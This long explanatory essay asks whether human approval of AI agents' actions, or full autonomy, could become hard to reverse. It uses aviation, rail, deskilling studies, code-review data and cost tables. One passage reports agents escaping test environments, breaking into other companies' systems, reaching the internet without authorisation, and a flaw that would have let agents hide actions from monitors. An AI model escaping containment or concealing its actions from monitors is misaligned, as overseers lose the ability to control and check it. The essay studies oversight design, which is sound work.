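Aviation has nevertheless removed a crew member before. Many airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 a presidential task force in the United States concluded that two people could safely fly new aircraft designed for them, and flight engineers disappeared as airlines retired older models. Evidence and new equipment supported that change. Today's two-pilot rule may persist because the evidence for removing it is poor, in which case keeping it isn't a mistake.

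Federal policy on crew size for American freight trains has moved back and forth. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum of two crew members for most trains in 2016 and withdrew the proposal in 2019. A federal court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. In April 2024 the agency issued a two-person rule with exceptions for some smaller operations, which railways challenged in court.

The large railways mostly ran two-person crews throughout, because their union agreements required it. In 2014 BNSF negotiated a deal to run some trains with one person aboard, but union members voted it down. A contract can therefore keep people in place even when the law doesn't require them, and an employer who wants to remove them has to offer terms the employees will accept.

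### When people approve almost everything

Approval can also remain as a formality after it has stopped working as a check. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. In March it reported that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, and introduced a mode in which another AI model screens actions instead.

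Users who turned approval off didn't always stop paying attention. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that some had moved to supervised autonomy. These are one company's figures for its own product. Programmers can also undo many of an agent's changes, so people may behave differently when approving payments or medical decisions. But the figures show that approval isn't locked in for this kind of work, since users can turn it off with a setting.

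A 93 per cent approval rate doesn't show whether people are checking carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are bad. A careful reviewer who refuses those 70 has the same approval rate as a careless one who refuses 70 at random and stops only about five of the bad ones. An employer could tell them apart by mixing deliberately bad requests in with the real ones, as airport security does when it adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans.

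Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The bakery's owner might approve an order for 500 kilos after glancing at her phone, and her approval would then count as evidence against her in a dispute.

Approval given without real review could be especially hard to remove. Clicking a button takes so little effort that few people will campaign to abolish it, and the seller of the agent gains a record that somebody else agreed to the action. Careful approval is easier to remove because it takes enough time that people notice.

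### When would persistence do harm?

The requirement to employ railway firemen outlived its original purpose. Firemen tended the fire on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but in 1937 American railways agreed with the unions to keep firemen on most of them. The unions argued that a second person in the cab made trains safer, but the railways came to regard the job as unnecessary. The railways could start to eliminate most of these jobs only after compulsory arbitration, which Congress ordered in 1963, and the two sides did not agree to phase out the rest until 1972.

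Suppose 2 per cent of an AI agent's requests are harmful, each of these would cost €300 if carried out, and a human reviewer stops half of them. Approval then prevents an average loss of €3 per request (0.02 × 0.5 × €300), so it is well worth having if a review takes 50 cents' worth of the reviewer's time.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Loss from each harmful action | Share the reviewer stops | Average loss prevented per request |
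|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €300 | 50% | €3.00 |
| 0.1% | €300 | 50% | €0.15 |
| 0.1% | €30,000 | 50% | €15.00 |
| 2% | €300 | 5% | €0.30 |

If the agent improves until only 0.1 per cent of its requests are harmful, approval costs more than it saves. The break-even point in this example is one harmful request in 300. But approval is still worthwhile for actions that could lose €30,000, so a rule that covers every action will become a burden much sooner than one limited to costly or irreversible ones. The last row shows that approval can also be a waste of time with a weak agent, if the reviewer hardly looks. (Whether reviewers can stay attentive as errors become rarer is a separate problem.)

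The calculation leaves out some reasons for keeping people involved, such as a patient's wish to have a doctor take responsibility for a diagnosis. It also compares approval only with no oversight, but Gaube and colleagues describe other kinds, such as having developers monitor results across many cases and retrain the system. The bakery could stop approving orders and instead check its accounts once a month.

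Deciding whether to remove approval also requires knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. A ban on single-pilot flights limits the evidence about how safe they would be, much as the shortage of gas-cooled reactors left their long-run cost unknown. Approval of AI actions does produce evidence, because the agent proposes each action before a person decides, and a record of proposals and refusals shows how often it would have gone wrong. But if reviewers approve almost everything without looking, the bakery has neither a safeguard nor the information it needs to decide whether to remove approval.

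## What could make full AI autonomy hard to reverse?

The bakery's owner can change a setting to stop approving her agent's orders, and she can change it back the next morning. After five years, going back may be harder because the employee who knew what flour should cost may have left and suppliers may expect an answer within seconds. Full autonomy would be locked in if no business could gain by being the only one to have a person approve or watch its agent's work again.

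The table lists five ways full AI autonomy might become hard to reverse. "Modelled" means someone has worked out the effect from stated assumptions, "observed" means someone has measured it, and "conjectured" means there is only an argument for it.

| Mechanism | Why going back gets harder | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | People get worse at tasks they no longer do | Modelled; observed in one study, but not in another |
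| Collective choice | A firm that checks its AI's work is slower than rivals that don't | Modelled, without data |
| Volume | AI produces more work than people can review | Observed in software |
| Commitment | An agent that nobody can overrule drives a harder bargain | Conjectured |
| Staff and processes | The people have left, and the work now runs at machine speed | Mostly conjectured |

### Skill that fades with disuse

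Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a person who faces a stream of similar tasks, delegates a share *p* of them to an AI and does the rest alone. The person's skill, *s*, and the AI's skill, *a*, both lie between 0 and 1. The average loss from poor work is (1 − *s*)² on tasks the person does and (1 − *a*)² on tasks the AI does.

Doing tasks alone builds skill, and delegating them lets it decay. The person also compares results, delegating more when the AI does better and less when it does worse. With the settings that Huang and Vishnoi use for illustration, the equations are

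rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − 2*ps*]

rate of change of *p* = 3*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

If the person always delegates the same share, their skill settles at the same level wherever it started, which is 0.54 for a share of 30 per cent. But if they adjust the share in response to results, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the person is less skilled than the AI and gets better results by delegating, so they delegate more, practise less and fall further behind, until they delegate everything and have no skill left. In the other, practice raises their skill above the AI's before they come to rely on it, so they delegate less and less and their skill keeps rising.

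The table gives the results of solving the equations for three people who all start with a skill of 0.4.

| AI's skill | Share delegated at the start | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | High skill, no delegation |
| 0.5 | 30% | No skill, everything delegated |
| 0.6 | 20% | No skill, everything delegated |

A better AI makes the low-skill outcome easier to fall into because people keep delegating more until their own work beats the AI's, which now takes more skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the low-skill outcome, and that every starting point leads there if the AI is skilled enough.

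The damage also stays hidden for longer when the AI is better. Someone who started with a skill of 0.4 and never used AI would eventually overtake the AI, and by then, if not sooner, the AI user's results would be worse than theirs. Overtaking an AI with a skill of 0.9 takes about fifteen times as long as overtaking one with a skill of 0.5.

Huang and Vishnoi call the model stylised and have not fitted it to data. They report that the two outcomes persist in several variants, including one where people learn something from the AI's output, although skill in the low-skill outcome then settles above zero. The model covers doing a task, and they leave checking someone else's work for later research. A person who reads an agent's proposals all day might keep enough skill to judge them. The model also assumes that people can become better than the AI, which won't be true of every task.

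### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without such software, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

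A fall of 6 percentage points is large, but the study was not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, lists other possible causes, including seasonal variation and a change in the mix of patients. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

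| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. They suggest the Polish result differed because those doctors were still using AI in other examinations, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using it.

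This is encouraging, but the Norwegian study didn't measure unaided work during the period with AI, so it can't show that a loss occurred and then faded. It could also have missed a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. Among the less experienced, three did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and ordinary learning over the study's many months could have hidden a loss.

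In both countries the doctor still carried out every examination, and the AI only pointed things out. Under full autonomy no person would do the task, so people might lose more skill, but neither study tested this.

### When everyone checks less

A firm whose staff can still check an AI's work may stop because its rivals have stopped. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies to this problem. If *n* users have adopted a way of working, the payoff from adopting it is

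*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

*P* is the quality of the outcome and *C* is the cost of the process, so the first term is larger when good results take little effort. The second term is Arthur's return from others' adoption. Hila changes the model by making quality depend on the number of adopters. He argues that quality falls past some threshold because undetected errors spread while people lose the ability to spot them.

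Suppose 100 firms produce reports with AI. Checking each report gives a quality of 10 and costs 2, while not checking gives a quality of 8 and costs 1. A firm's payoff rises by 0.02 for each firm using the same method. Once more than 40 firms have stopped checking, each additional firm that stops lowers the quality of unchecked reports by 0.06.

| | Payoff from checking | Payoff from not checking |
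|---|---|---|
| All the other firms check | 7.00 | 8.02 |
| None of the other firms check | 5.02 | 6.40 |

Each firm does better by not checking, whatever the others do, so they all stop and get 6.40 instead of 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the best choice for each individual leaves everyone worse off. It is also lock-in, but it isn't path dependent, because the firms would all stop checking regardless of the order in which they decide.

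The effect of a penalty for unchecked work can depend on when it is introduced. If the penalty is 1.2 from the start, the first firm to stop checking would get 6.82 instead of 7, so no firm stops. If the same penalty is introduced after every firm has stopped, a firm that went back to checking would get 5.02 instead of 5.20, so no firm goes back.

Hila thinks lock-in of this kind can break down if errors become common enough. If each additional firm lowered quality by 0.1 instead of 0.06, about 17 of the 100 firms would keep checking, and every firm would get only about 5.4. He says full lock-in could also be prevented if a lasting minority kept checking because they care about accuracy or understanding, or if institutions required firms to disclose their use of AI, record their sources and submit to audits.

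The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that other people's unchecked AI work makes one's own worse. That is plausible where firms reuse one another's text or code, but much less plausible for a bakery ordering flour. Hila offers no data on whether the threshold exists or where it lies, and leaves out improvements in AI, which could raise quality faster than errors spread.

### More work than people can review

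The data on volume are better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double their output within a year. The paper measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

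| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share labelled as written by AI | Almost none | About 90% |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Reviewers did more reviews than before, but most of the extra ones were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. To comment on 39 per cent of pull requests again, reviewers would have to comment on almost twice as many as they do now.

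The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so its output probably increased more than most firms' would. With stricter controls, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI.

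The study covers a shift away from human review but no attempt to return to it. The company could still require a person to review every change, but it would have to hire reviewers or accept slower work. AI-written changes already took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to approval. Towards the end of the study, the company began to replace human review with AI review and automatic approval for some changes.

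The pattern is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the code changes that showed no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting by contributor removed this gap. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30.

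AI reviewers may not solve the problem either. The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) do not support the idea that they remove the difficulty of reviewing so much code. Between 39 and 46 per cent of the developers had AI draft review comments that a person then handled, while 13 to 23 per cent let it comment by itself, so most had not handed review over completely.

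### An agent that won't compromise

A firm might also keep people out of decisions because their presence weakens its bargaining position. In his column *Two Models for Agentic AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) contrasts AI that advises people with AI that acts for them. He imagines a company buying a part from a supplier that has no other customers. If the buyer is known for accepting only the lowest possible price, the supplier may have to agree to it. Few people have the nerve to bargain like this, but developers could train an agent to do so every time. If the AI only advises, a person can still compromise, so the supplier has a reason to try persuading them.

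Suppose the part costs the supplier €60 to make and is worth €100 to the buyer. Two people would split the gain by agreeing on €80. A buyer's agent that refuses to pay more than €61 leaves the supplier with €1, which is better than nothing. A supplier's agent might refuse to accept less than €99. The table shows each side's gain, with the buyer's first.

| | A person sells | An uncompromising agent sells |
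|---|---|---|
| A person buys | €20, €20 | €1, €39 |
| An uncompromising agent buys | €39, €1 | €0, €0 |

Acemoglu compares a world in which everyone has such agents to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. The first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves, both die.

His argument implies some pressure on firms to copy their rivals, though he doesn't claim that they would have to. If firms meet at random, a firm does better with an agent than with a human negotiator until 95 per cent of firms have agents. By then about nine deals in ten would fail, and the average gain would be about €2 a deal instead of €20. But no firm would gain by going back to a human negotiator, who would mostly face agents and have to accept €1.

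Acemoglu offers no data or formal model, and the figures above come from an extreme case. Most buyers and sellers can go elsewhere, and contracts and norms of fairness limit how hard anyone can bargain. Owners would notice that most of their deals were failing and could tell their agents to accept less, which would reduce the damage without bringing people back into the decision. The advantage also depends on the other side believing that nobody can overrule the agent, which may be hard to prove.

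### Lost staff and machine speed

Once a process runs without people, a firm may reorganise around it. Suppose an insurer's staff decide 1,000 small claims a day and spend six minutes on each, which takes 13 people. AI agents take over, the staff leave, and because decisions are now instant, customers' own AI agents start to send in 10,000 claims a day. Restoring human approval would then take 125 people at six minutes per claim, and even at one minute per claim it would take 21, more than the 13 who did the work before.

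The insurer's partners may adapt too. If repair shops' agents expect an answer within seconds and send their business elsewhere when they don't get one, an insurer that paused for human approval would lose customers. This network effect would lock all insurers into full autonomy, rather than just making it expensive for one of them to go back.

This is mostly conjecture. He and colleagues saw one company rebuild its review process around AI, but they didn't study whether it lost reviewers or could get them back. Its code reviewers were mostly developers, who still had other work to do. A firm that employs people only to approve an agent's actions would be more likely to let them go.

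### Can people take the work back?

The strongest reason to doubt that autonomy would be permanent is that people can relearn skills. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear lasting loss, and even in Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person with any skill left recovers if they stop delegating. Recovery takes longer the further skill has fallen, and someone with a skill of 0.1 needs about four times as long to reach 0.5 as someone with 0.4. A firm can avoid the worst of this if its staff keep doing some of the work. In the model, a person who always delegates 10 per cent of tasks keeps a skill of 0.82, while one who delegates half keeps 0.33.

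Firms can also keep logs, which a new employee could learn from. An agent's record of what it bought, from whom and at what price may be more complete than anything the bakery's former employee wrote down. But a log helps only someone who can recognise a bad decision, and it may not explain the agent's reasons. It also would not contain the tacit knowledge that the bakery lost when the former employee left.

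Finally, firms can rehire. A single insurer that wanted its claims staff back could recruit from competitors or train new people, at a cost it could estimate in advance. This switching cost would be worth paying if the agents' mistakes were expensive enough. Rehiring would be much harder if the whole industry had stopped training claims staff at about the same time, because experienced people would have retired and nobody would be left to teach beginners.

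These remedies work best against the loss of skill and staff, which a firm can repair by itself, and less well against competition. A firm with excellent reviewers would still be slower than rivals that didn't check, and a skilled negotiator would still face agents that refused to compromise. Firms in that position would need to change together, for example under a legal duty to have people approve certain decisions. As the example of the 100 firms shows, bringing people back may take a stronger rule than keeping them involved would have.

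## Has either AI arrangement locked in, and is it the worse one?

As far as anyone outside the firms can tell, neither human approval nor full autonomy had locked in by the end of November 2026. During the year many programmers began letting their coding agents act without approval, while several banks and AI companies tightened their control over agents. None of them had to wait for everyone else to change too. But this evidence covers less than a year, and some pressures towards lock-in, such as the retirement of people who know how to do the work, would take much longer to appear.

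### New models every few weeks

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since early 2024, and the typical lead has lasted about seven weeks. If an early lead in AI models worked as it does in Arthur's model, one company would have pulled away by now.

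The index measures what models can do, not who uses them, so customers might stay with a supplier that has fallen behind. But they do have alternatives. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Agent tools are fairly portable too, since a firm that connects its accounts through the Model Context Protocol can change models without rebuilding the connection. What an agent has learned on the job may be harder to move. On 17 November Microsoft began rolling out Copilot Autopilot, which Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes as an agent with its own identity, memory and tools. A firm that left such a product after two years might have to teach a new agent everything the old one had learned about the firm's suppliers. Schieferdecker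 (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new path dependencies in software because agents increasingly work from specifications, tests and logs that other agents helped to produce, which makes control over that material more valuable.

Fast turnover shows that users aren't stuck with a model, but it is little evidence of whether they are stuck with an arrangement. A firm could replace its model every seven weeks and still never put a person back in charge of approving payments, just as the islanders could change cars as often as they liked and keep driving on the same side of the road.

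Adoption figures are only slightly more helpful, because they don't show how many firms let agents act without approval. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported the same month that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites an older McKinsey figure of about 78 per cent for businesses using AI for at least one purpose. The Census Bureau's figure is much lower partly because most American firms are small. Most firms therefore have no agents to become dependent on, while large firms are adopting them quickly.

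### What happened when agents misbehaved

In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expects to pause again. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also halted some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet from test environments.

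OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access during training, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its agents but didn't announce that people would approve each action.

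METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. A firm with such a flaw could believe it was supervising its agents when some were in effect fully autonomous. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

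The banks are a better test because they use agents in ordinary business. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized American banks responded to the OpenAI incidents by limiting which systems their agents could reach and how long the agents could work, and by planning how to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* gives more of the same report. No bank had suffered such an incident. One source said that banks also need to record what each agent did and whether a person approved it.

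Each bank could do this alone because its customers don't care which passwords its internal agents hold. The banks have also blocked other companies' agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. If most banks do the same, a shopper's agent won't be able to pay without the shopper's approval, even if the shopper trusts it. This could help keep human approval in place for payments, whatever the card networks decide.

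Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two scenarios of gradual loss of control over AI for including only feedbacks that make the problem worse. He thinks societies would notice, argue and organise against what was happening. The banks became more careful after other firms' accidents, which fits his criticism. But he also lists lock-in among the mechanisms that could shape the outcome, so he isn't claiming that people will always correct their course.

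An AI company that goes slower than its rivals loses ground to them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index.

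Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company's products kept shipping on schedule. The post does accept that something was delayed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei also wants Congress to make every leading AI company wait 60 to 90 days, which is what one would expect if Anthropic can slow down alone but finds it expensive.

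All of these firms still had the people they needed to restrict their agents. Nobody has yet reported what happens when a company dismisses its reviewers, runs a process without them for five years and then tries to reinstate review.

### Is the first choice the freest one?

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. Their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes once the initial commitments are made" (quoted in Leach). If this is also true of AI agents, the defaults that companies and governments choose in the 2020s will matter more than anything they do later.

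Leach applies this to six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She examined 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, who overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. In her reading, they described AI in ways that made some kinds of regulation seem impractical or even un-American. She draws a warning from Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. It eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, and its critics were dismissed as opponents of progress. Her study shows who spoke early and what they said, but it can't show that the hearings permanently closed off any option.

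The argument against Winner is that a software default is easier to change than a tomato harvester. An app maker can add or remove an approval step in an update, and the banks rewrote their agents' permissions within months of the July incident. Of his three sources of rigidity, equipment matters least here, because the same computers can run an agent with or without a person approving its actions. Investment matters more once firms have paid for certified overseers or reorganised their work around instant decisions. Habit may matter most, since a person who has clicked "approve" thousands of times without reading can keep doing it after the software changes.

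So Winner's claim seems too strong for the setting itself and more plausible for the organisation around it. A firm that can reverse a norm with an update this year may need new staff, new contracts and a change in the law to reverse it in ten years. As with Arthur's early subsidies, changing course is easiest early on, when people know least about the options.

### Do people and AI do better together?

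Approval adds a second opinion, but it doesn't necessarily improve results. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but clear loss, though it still did much better than people without AI.

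Pairing people with an AI gave better results than people alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse results than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. For every 100 reviews, people must have changed about four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent.

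Combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions, such as classifying an image, and seemed to do better on creating content, such as text. That gain is uncertain because only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. In nearly all the experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, which is close to a human-in-the-loop arrangement.

These experiments are dated because their AI systems were far weaker than current ones. On Epoch AI's index, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 161, a difference about four times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The pattern in the results will probably last, and it suggests that human approval will become harmful on more tasks as AI overtakes people on them, unless people get better at knowing when to defer.

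A 2024 experiment in medicine fits that pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The written cases already contained the relevant facts, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace a doctor who has to examine the patient.

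A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, covering about 106,000 women, divided the work differently. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, AI scored the scans for risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest risk while one read the rest. This group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary screening, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The gain came from using AI to decide which scans should have a second reader.

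### Where review stops paying

Accuracy scores count every mistake equally, so a person who lowers the average score may still be worth employing if they stop the expensive mistakes. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A reviewer costs $5 per payment and catches 60 per cent of errors, and each error that gets through costs $10,000. If a share *p* of payments contain an error, review saves an average of 0.6 × $10,000 × *p* = $6,000*p* per payment, which exceeds the reviewer's $5 cost only if *p* is above 1 in 1,200.

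When an agent makes one error in 400 payments, a $5 review saves $15 on average. When the same reviewer checks an agent that makes one error in 5,000, a review saves $1.20, so the company loses $3.80 each time. The table shows how the break-even error rate changes when something other than the agent changes.

| What changes | Review pays if errors exceed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,200 |
| An error costs $100,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
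| An error costs $500 | 1 in 60 |
| A tired reviewer catches only 15% of errors | 1 in 300 |
| The reviewer also refuses 1 good payment in 100, at a cost of $100 each time | 1 in 1,000 |

Reviewers can also miss a larger share of errors when better agents make errors rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners do. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Suppose the payment agent improves from one error in 400 to one in 800. If the reviewer still caught 60 per cent of errors, review would save $7.50 per payment and remain worthwhile. If the catch rate fell to 30 per cent, review would save only $3.75.

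Improvement alone doesn't make approval obsolete, because companies may respond to a better agent by trusting it with more. If the error rate fell to one in 4,000 but the company allowed payments ten times as large, so that an error cost $100,000, review would again save $15 per payment.

The example so far compares approval with no oversight at all. Under supervised autonomy, one person might watch many payments at once, at a cost of 50 cents each, and stop 30 per cent of the errors before the money leaves. Comparing all three arrangements gives a different answer for each range of error rates:

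| Agent's error rate | Best arrangement |
|---|---|
| Above about 1 in 670 | Human approval |
| Between about 1 in 670 and 1 in 6,000 | Supervised autonomy |
| Below 1 in 6,000 | Full autonomy |

An agent that started at one error in 100 and halved its error rate every four months would cross the first of these thresholds in about 11 months and the second in about two years. A law or industry standard that fixed one arrangement for all payments could therefore be right when written and wrong soon afterwards. A company might also use the same agent to send marketing emails, where an error does little harm, and to close customers' accounts, where the person watching may notice an error too late. It would need to give the agent full autonomy over the emails but require approval before it closed an account.

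The error rate can also jump for a day, so an agent that is usually safe to leave alone may need a person's approval just after a failure. After a Microsoft 365 outage on 12 and 13 November, the council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment services closed over the weekend and reopened them one at a time after checks. Eurasia Review warns that an agent might retry an unfinished order after an outage and buy the same goods twice.

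### What would reveal the wrong arrangement?

The company needs to know the agent's true error rate for each kind of action. Its approval records won't provide this, since they omit any errors the reviewers missed. It could instead have someone thoroughly check a random sample of payments. If about 3,600 checks found no errors, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,200. For errors that cost $100,000, the threshold is 1 in 12,000, and the company would need about 36,000 error-free checks. At that scale, firms using the same agent would do better to pool their results.

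Frequent model changes make this harder. A company that checked 100 payments a day would need 36 days to reach 3,600, and a new model might replace the old one two weeks later. The new model's error rate might be lower on average but higher on one kind of payment, so the count should start again with each change of model.

The reviewers also need testing, for example with planted errors. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent, which is precise enough for most decisions. If the rate falls year after year, the AI is operating with something closer to full autonomy, even though the company is still paying for approval.

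Finally, the company has to know how hard it would be to change. It could switch the agent off for a day every few months and measure how much work its staff completed. If the figure kept falling, full autonomy would be getting harder to leave, but slow staff would point to a switching cost that the company could overcome alone. It could also send a random tenth of its orders through human approval and see whether suppliers took their business elsewhere because of the delay. If they did, that would point to a network effect, which the company couldn't overcome alone.

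Together these figures would show whether an arrangement had become a remediable error. Suppose the company makes 100,000 payments a year and its agent's error rate has fallen to one in 5,000. Having reviewers approve the payments then costs $500,000 a year and prevents $120,000 of losses, so dropping approval would repay a one-off cost of $300,000 within ten months. If the agent instead made an error in one payment in 400 and the company had no reviewers, the mistake would be operating without them. Reviewers would save $1 million a year after their own cost, enough to justify spending several hundred thousand dollars to hire and train them.
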